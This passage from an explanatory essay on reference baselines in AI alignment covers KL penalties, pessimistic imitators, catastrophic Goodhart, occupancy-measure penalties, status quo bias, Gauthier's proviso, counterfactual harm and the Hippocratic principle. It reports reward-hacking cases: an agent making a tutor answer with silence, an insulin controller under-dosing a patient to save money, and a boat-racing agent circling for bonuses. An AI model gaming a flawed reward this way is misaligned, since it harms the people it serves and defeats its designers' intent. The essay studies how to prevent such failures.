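If a policy always produces one behaviour and its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, the reference produces that behaviour in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as we would expect from the nurse example.

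This 2024 result supports only part of the theorem. It shows an agent steering an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, but silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event. The harm was that the teacher was rude, and the agent had only one trainable layer on top of Mixtral.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that assigns less probability to actions when there is uncertainty about what the trusted person would do. It uses a set of plausible models of that person and assigns each action the lowest probability given by any model in the set.

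| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Second model | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The first model gives action C zero probability, so the imitator does too. The remaining 20 per cent is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Every log ratio is then at least as large as it would be with the real person as the reference, so

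KL(π‖imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person)

A limit on the policy's KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the person. If the person would never give the overdose, neither will any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator. A designer can make the true description as likely as they want to stay in the set by keeping enough models, provided it was one of the original candidates.

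The drawback is that the agent may often have to stop and ask. If the models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero and the agent can't act at all. In earlier work, Cohen and colleagues proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time, so requests become rare. But the agent could still make many requests. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

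The ideal version is also impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that forbidding everything a person would never do may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

### Rare replies with enormous rewards

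A small KL divergence can also permit a large error if the reward is sometimes very wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reply's reward as its true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as is common with financial returns.

Suppose a policy increases the share of replies with rewards above some high threshold t to 10/t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The next table compares the policy's KL divergence from the reference when rewards under the reference exceed t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−t) (a light tail).

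| Threshold t | Share of replies above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.68 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by 10 falls towards zero as the threshold rises, and the same is true for an increase of 1,000 or a million. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the replies that receive them needn't be any good. And if true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference can't be much better than the reference on average. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails, because the sum it divides by to make the probabilities add up to 1 is infinite.

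They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality as far as we like if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, they sampled tens of thousands of token sequences and scored them with two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that one of the models scored too highly. Even the best one was an inefficient way to raise the average reward, because using it 1 per cent of the time would add less than 0.03 for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy.

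These 2024 measurements suggest that the two models were safe from this failure, but they don't show that a KL penalty is enough. Other researchers had already found that training too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality aren't independent. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the heavy-tailed case, but it can introduce a new error. A trading agent, for example, would receive no further penalty for losses beyond the limit.

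The penalty can fail on ordinary outputs too. *GARDO* (2025), which studies diffusion models, notes that if the reference gives two outputs equal probability, the reward alone determines which becomes more likely. At β = 0.1, an output whose reward is too high by 0.5 becomes 148 times as common as an equally good alternative.

### Measuring where actions lead

When an agent acts many times, small differences from the reference policy can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin controller whose reward put too much weight on saving money. The controller learned to give slightly less insulin in each dose than the reference policy would have, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

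They propose penalising changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. This is the policy's occupancy measure, μ_π(s, a), in which later visits count for less. They compare it with the reference policy's using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = E_π[μ_π(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1]

The χ² divergence averages the ratio of the time the agent spends in each state to the time the reference policy spends there, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in a state where the reference policy spends only a millionth, that state adds about 100 to the χ² divergence but only 0.09 to the KL divergence.

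They assume that the flawed reward has a positive correlation ρ with the true one across the reference policy's visits. If G is the gain in flawed reward over the reference, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/ρ)·[G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the same gain requires χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, and the agent may be worse than the reference.

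Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulations. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
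| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The penalty on actions prevented disaster in every task but hardly improved on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. The results depended on where the actions led, as with the car that crashes if nobody steers. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, because the reply is the whole episode, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

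Nobody can calculate the divergence in visits directly when the environment is large, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. According to Kwa and colleagues, switching from actions to visits doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem if the penalty still uses KL.

### Corrections and tests in 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that the penalty in the 2024 paper gives only a weak guarantee against the worst possible true reward. They consider every reward function with the assumed correlation and train the agent against the worst of them. In the same units as before, the agent maximises

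ρG − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − G²)

This penalises only the part of the departure that the gain in flawed reward doesn't account for. It also raises the penalty's weight relative to the reward from √(1 − ρ²) to √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, with the largest increases when the flawed reward is poor. At ρ = 0.8 the weight rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and at ρ = 0.3 from 0.95 to 3.2. In five simulated environments, the new method consistently beat the old one on worst-case reward.

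The correlation is measured only over states the reference policy visits, so the true reward in other states could be arbitrarily bad. The correction doesn't extend to those states, so both guarantees cover only policies that stay within the states the reference policy sometimes visits.

That restriction can also rule out good behaviour. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of 5. The policy the designer wants earns 8 and has a divergence of 4 from the reference, while a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward earns 20 and has a divergence of 5. The penalty weight λ must be above 12 for the wanted policy to beat the exploit, but below 0.75 for it to beat the reference, so no λ makes the wanted policy the best of the three.

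Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, found that often no λ ranks a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and an exploiting policy. They compared the three policies in four gridworlds, using two divergences and two ways of adding randomness to the policies, with ten runs for each of the 16 combinations. In nine combinations, no λ worked in any run. The test was generous because each run could have its own λ, but it covered only tiny gridworlds.

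Their alternative compares two predicted policies instead of using a reference policy. When the agent has a surprising experience, it predicts what policy it would learn with that experience and without it. It scores both policies by its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Like the stepwise inaction baseline, this isolates the effect of a single step, but here the step is learning from one experience. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks, where training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

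Ackermann and colleagues, who tested reference resets, also suggest penalising the size of the policy gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters. This penalty needs no trusted policy. It is meant to guide training towards regions where the learned reward is accurate, without limiting how far the policy can move.

Both methods still need something trustworthy at the start. Opryshko and colleagues first had to train their agent on data without exploits, and without that training it did no better than an ordinary agent. The comparison also fails if the agent already values the wrong thing. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. If its initial training had taught it to value the bonuses, it would have accepted every experience that helped it collect more.

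## Status quo bias, harm and baselines chosen on moral grounds

A disagreement point, a starting state or a reference policy usually describes the world as it is, or as it would be if someone had done nothing. That world may be unfair or bad in other ways, and a rule that measures from it can protect things nobody would defend on their merits. One remedy is to ask for a reason whenever a rule favours the status quo. Another is to choose a baseline on moral grounds, for instance how well off people would be if nobody had wronged them.

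### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as irrationally preferring an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study it cites, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had a very reliable supply, and others had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60.2 per cent chose to keep their existing service and 5.7 per cent chose the service the second group had. In the second group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their existing service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the results of any single study could have other explanations, but say that further experiments have ruled out many of them.

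Changing the baseline in a description can also change what people choose. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects imagined a disease that would kill 600 people. Offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance of no deaths, only 22 per cent chose it. The baseline is a world where everyone dies in the first description and a world where nobody dies in the second.

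The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. In Bostrom and Ord's main example, someone thinks it would be bad to raise average human intelligence. We then ask them whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Few levels of any quantity have this property, so they need to explain why the present one does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

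An impact penalty with a starting-state baseline treats the present value of everything it measures as the best one. If x₀ is today's value of some quantity x, a penalty of λ|x − x₀| is zero at x₀ and grows in both directions. A designer who uses this penalty should explain why raising x and lowering x would both make things worse.

Keeping the status quo is sometimes right even when it is not the best possible state, because changing it can cost too much. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, where few people doubt that the metric system is better but the cost of switching might exceed the benefit. Making everyone four inches taller would mean changing clothes, buildings and vehicles, with no obvious benefit to justify the expense. But transition costs are usually paid once, while benefits can last. A change that costs 30 and brings in 2 a year is a bad idea for someone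 who will be gone in ten years but a good one for a country that expects to last a century.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which takes such drawbacks into account. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a safe, permanent therapy would exactly cancel the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent. If it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the chemical.

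The story separates two meanings of "status quo". One is the present level of intelligence, and the other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes. These are the same ideas as the starting-state and inaction baselines. The story works because the two baselines lead to opposite choices once the chemical disappears.

### Two groups and a shared model

Suppose two groups use the same language model. The first gets a benefit of 0.8 and the second gets 0.2. An improvement would raise the total to 1.5, which the developer could divide between them in any way.

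If today's payoffs are the disagreement point, the split formula gives the first group (1.5 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 1.05 and the second 0.45. Each gains 0.25, so the gap between them stays at 0.6. If the disagreement point is zero for both, each group gets 0.75.

A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's odds between replies that earn equal rewards. Suppose 80 per cent of the reference model's replies suit the first group, 20 per cent suit the second, and both kinds earn the same reward. The best policy then keeps the odds at 4 to 1 for every positive β. If the groups' benefits followed those odds, the new total would split into 1.2 and 0.3, and the gap would widen. Replies that suit the second group would need a reward 1.39β higher than the others to make the odds even.

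| Rule and baseline | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Nash, from today's payoffs | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Nash, from zero | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| KL penalty, equal rewards | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

An impact penalty counts correcting the inequality as impact. Suppose the deviation measure adds up the absolute changes in the two groups' benefits since the start. Moving to (1.05, 0.45) counts as 0.5 and moving to (0.75, 0.75) counts as 0.6. If the agent's task reward is the total benefit, the unequal outcome scores 1.5 − 0.5λ and the equal one scores 1.5 − 0.6λ, so the agent prefers to keep the gap for any positive λ. Counting only losses gives the same preference, because the equal outcome takes 0.05 from the first group.

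That loss matters for bargaining too, because the first group will refuse an agreement that gives it 0.75 if it can keep using the present model. An arbitrator looking for a fair split has to ask where the 0.8 and 0.2 came from. The first group may have paid for most of the model's development, or its language may just be more common in the training text.

We can apply the reversal test here by holding the total fixed. Someone who opposes moving benefits to the second group should say whether it would be good to take some away from that group. If they oppose both, they have to explain what is special about an 80/20 split. An even split is easier to defend. Bostrom and Ord note that when a person has average welfare, changing it in either direction makes society less equal, so a concern for equality is a reason to leave that person's welfare unchanged.

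### Is the present already arranged to suit people?

One general argument for starting from the present, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues, is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A designer therefore mostly needs to tell an agent what to leave alone. For example, an unbroken vase on a busy table suggests that people have been careful around it. Penalising large changes is then a rough substitute for the preferences the designer didn't write down.

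This is a reason for favouring the present, so a designer who relies on it isn't showing status quo bias as Bostrom and Ord define it. But the reason is stronger for some features of the world than for others. It applies well to furniture, which people would have moved if they disliked where it was, but poorly to air pollution, which is mostly a by-product of other things people wanted. In the two-group example, the present suits one group much better than the other.

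Lindner and colleagues give an example of the problem with penalising all change alike. An AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward for production, minus λ for each tonne of waste it releases beyond what an idle plant would. Suppose two reactions make the same amount of product, worth 10, but one releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. At λ = 1, the toxic reaction scores 8 and the harmless one scores 5. The toxic reaction scores higher at every positive λ, so raising the penalty never makes the system switch to the harmless reaction, and above λ = 5 it scores best by keeping the plant idle.

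They also imagine that the system discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. It should obviously capture the carbon dioxide, but a penalty on all change gives it a reason not to. A measure that ignored improvements would remove that reason but, as in the water-vat experiment, would give the system no reason to help.

The obvious remedy is to give different effects different values. But the designer then has to decide how good or bad each effect is, and much of the appeal of an impact penalty was avoiding that work. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem. Using the present as a baseline requires less knowledge, but the designer still needs a description of the present and some evidence that the features this baseline protects are worth keeping.

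### Gauthier's rule against profiting from harm

Social contract theories derive moral or political rules from what people would agree to in some initial situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this situation to the "no agreement position" in bargaining theory, so these theories need a disagreement point too. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier rejected two existing proposals for this point because they allow people to gain an advantage by harming others before the bargaining begins. One, from the economist James Buchanan, started from what people would have if everyone pursued their own interests without cooperating. The other, from John Harsanyi, started from the threats each side would choose, as in Nash's threat game.

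Gauthier's own rule, the Lockean proviso, forbids people to improve their position by making someone else's worse. Both changes are measured against how each person would have done without any interaction. The one exception is that people may make others worse off when that is the only way to avoid becoming worse off themselves. The rule is named after John Locke's view that people may take land and goods from nature if they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

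Suppose two farmers would each produce 40 if they had never met. The first raids the second every year, which leaves the first with 50 and the second with 20. If the raiding and guarding stopped and they worked together, they could produce 100 in total.

| Disagreement point | First farmer | Second farmer |
|---|---|---|
| The raids (50, 20) | 65 | 35 |
| No interaction (40, 40) | 50 | 50 |

Gauthier used his own bargaining rule, but for two people it is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives the same splits as Nash's here.

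One of Gauthier's arguments for the proviso is about whether people will keep a deal after making it. The second farmer might accept 35 to end the raids, but would have had 40 if the first had never existed. The second therefore has little reason to keep the bargain once the first has given up raiding. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier's summary of the victim's position: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

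This explains why the second farmer might commit to refusing anything less than 50, but the first can equally commit to raiding again unless offered at least 65. Under the proviso, the second farmer is in the right. But Gauthier wanted to derive morality from each person's rational pursuit of their own aims, and it isn't clear why those aims would support one commitment over the other.

Using no interaction as the baseline can also give strange results. Suppose the valley has a single spring, and the first farmer would produce 60 with all the water. The proviso then lets this farmer take all of it, even if that ruins the second, because sharing would leave the first with less than 60. It also lets someone keep dumping waste into a river, because they would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream and so aren't gaining from the people they harm.

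The proviso also protects only those with whom others want to cooperate. If the second farmer were too ill to work, the first would lose nothing by not making a deal, and the argument about keeping bargains would have no force. Many people think the sick farmer has at least as strong a claim to protection as a healthy one.

*Liberties, Not Rights* disputes Gauthier's attempt to derive property rights from the proviso. It argues that the proviso leaves people free to use land and materials but gives them few rights to stop others from interfering. If so, we need a separate theory of ownership to determine what each farmer brings to the bargain. Even with such a theory, we would still have to know what each would have had without the other. This is manageable for two strangers on neighbouring farms, but much harder for peoples who have traded, fought and intermarried for centuries.

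### Threats, offers and the expected course of events

Gauthier adapted his reading of Locke from Robert Nozick, who had earlier proposed a different baseline for separating threats from offers. Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" uses the normal and expected course of events as the baseline. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's choice worse than they would normally be, and an offer if it makes them better. A robber who will shoot you unless you pay is making a threat, because people who keep their money don't normally get shot. A shopkeeper who will hand over bread if you pay is making an offer, because giving away money doesn't normally get you bread.

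In the earlier example, Alice has a device that could cost Bob $1,000, and she will leave it unused if he pays her $500. Suppose she instead has a machine that would earn Bob $1,000, and she will run it for $500. In both cases, paying leaves Bob $500 better off than refusing, but the baseline determines whether Alice is making a threat or an offer. Demanding money not to use the device is a threat because Bob could expect to be left alone, whereas charging for the machine is an offer because he had no reason to expect the earnings.

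"Expected" can mean predicted or morally required, and Nozick uses both meanings. In one of his cases, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggests using whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would rather the owner behaved as he should, so the proposal is a threat.

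The suggestion can also favour what usually happens over what morality requires. Nozick describes a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict but one day refuses to sell unless the addict beats someone up. The dealer has no duty to sell drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so his demand is also a threat.

Treutlein's idea that rational agents can refuse coercive agreements needs a test for which agreements are coercive. Applying Nozick's test requires knowing how the parties usually treat each other and what they owe each other, so it can't serve as a neutral starting point for working out those obligations. It is also hard to apply to parties with no shared history, such as two newly built AI systems, because they don't yet have a usual way of treating each other.

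### Harm measured from a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm an action does to a person by comparing it with a default action. Let U be the person's utility after the action and U₀ what it would have been after the default. The expected harm is

h = E[max(0, U₀ − U)]

where each comparison is between two outcomes for the same person in the same circumstances. An agent that wants to avoid harm maximises expected utility minus λh. This resembles an impact penalty that counts only losses, except that it measures a person's welfare instead of the state of the world. Costless carbon capture would incur no penalty unless it left someone worse off.

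The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, half of whom would have recovered untreated.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
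| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8. With no treatment as the default, only treatment 2 does harm, so an agent with λ = 1 scores treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 2 at 0.7. Richens and colleagues also applied the definition to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent but symptom improvement by only 2 per cent.

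We can't work out the last row of the table from survival rates alone, because nobody can both take and not take a treatment. The definition therefore requires a causal model of what would have happened to each patient. It also requires the patient's utility function and a default action.

Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, but they use a standard puzzle about omissions to show that the choice can determine whether someone has done harm. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, which he would have enjoyed. If her default is to keep the clubs, she has not harmed him. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, her default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him.

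Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual.

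They argue that a default action can hide real harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the harm counts as zero. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case but use giving no treatment as the default, which yields the intuitive answer that the treatment harmed the patient.

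The two accounts differ in a case that Richens and colleagues raise in reply. Alice again keeps her golf clubs, which she has no duty to give away. Unknown to her, Eve plans to rob Bob, but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Bob has no club, so Eve robs him. Suppose Bob's utility is 0 if he is robbed, 1 if he is safe without clubs and 2 if he is safe with them.

| Account | Did Eve harm Bob? | Did Alice harm Bob? |
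|---|---|---|
| Default action: Eve doesn't rob, Alice keeps the clubs | Yes | No |
| Default welfare: any level above 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Default welfare: 0 | No | No |

The default level has to be above 0 for Eve's robbery to count as harm. But Bob also ends up below that level because of Alice, and would have had 2 if she had given him the clubs. Beckers and colleagues could accept that Alice harmed Bob, since they allow that omissions can cause harm, such as failing to water a neighbour's plants after promising to. But Alice made no promise, and most people would say that she failed to benefit Bob rather than harmed him. Using a different default level for each person would remove the problem, but someone would first have to decide what each of them owed Bob, and choosing a default action requires the same decision.

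Beckers and colleagues also show that whether an action counts as harmful can depend on which alternatives were available. To avoid a stationary car, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more seriously. If being uninjured is the default, the swerve harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can say it wasn't "strictly" harmful because the alternative was worse. Bob answers that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If he is right, the swerve was strictly harmful. Their definition therefore requires a list of what the car could have done, as well as a default level and a causal model. They don't claim that there is always one correct list or default, and they see it as an advantage that their definition shows exactly where people disagree.

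### Doing no worse than the user alone

Vanessa Kosoy, who also proposed the agents that can hand decisions to a person, has suggested a rule for AI systems called the Hippocratic principle. An AI should not make things worse than they would have been if its user had handled them alone. The comparison uses expected values, and the probabilities come from the user's own beliefs:

E_user[U | AI helps] ≥ E_user[U | user acts alone]

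Kosoy argues for the principle by considering a user who has such an AI and is deciding whether to run it or keep looking for a better design. The user could look for a better design alone, so by the user's own beliefs, running the AI is at least as good as continuing to look.

Suppose a user's own investment plan would earn 60. The AI has a plan that would earn 100 if it works and nothing if it fails, and the user thinks success and failure are equally likely. Following the AI's plan at once has an expected value of 50, so the principle forbids it, even if the AI has good reason to think it will work. But suppose a free test would show whether the plan works, and the user would trust the result. The AI can run the test, then follow its plan if the result is good and leave the user to invest alone if it isn't. This policy has an expected value of 80, so the principle allows it.

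This baseline avoids the problem of unsafe inaction, because an AI driving on a motorway is compared with the user driving, not with an empty driver's seat. It also lets the AI make large improvements, such as capturing carbon, without a penalty for changing the world. But an AI that drives only as well as its user also satisfies the principle, so a designer who wants more than that needs a further objective.

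The principle places no conditions on the user's aims. An AI that helped a burglar as competently as the burglar could have worked alone would satisfy it, whatever happened to the householder. If each of the two groups in the earlier example had its own AI, both AIs could satisfy the principle and leave the gap between the groups unchanged.

The baseline may also move over time. A user who has relied on an AI for years may have forgotten how to manage without it. If each decision is compared with what the user could now do alone, the user's declining skill makes the AI's task easier, and the AI has no reason to prevent the decline. If the comparison is with what the user could do when they first switched the AI on, the lost skill counts against the AI. This is the choice between stepwise inaction and inaction baselines, with the user's own efforts in place of doing nothing.

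To apply the principle, an AI needs to know what the user values, what the user would have done and how well the user expects that would have turned out. People often misjudge how well their own choices would turn out. According to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, one of Kosoy's schemes "relies on the human as an oracle for expected utility". If users overestimate how well they would manage alone, the AI will hold back when it could help, and if they underestimate it, the AI can satisfy the principle while leaving them worse off.
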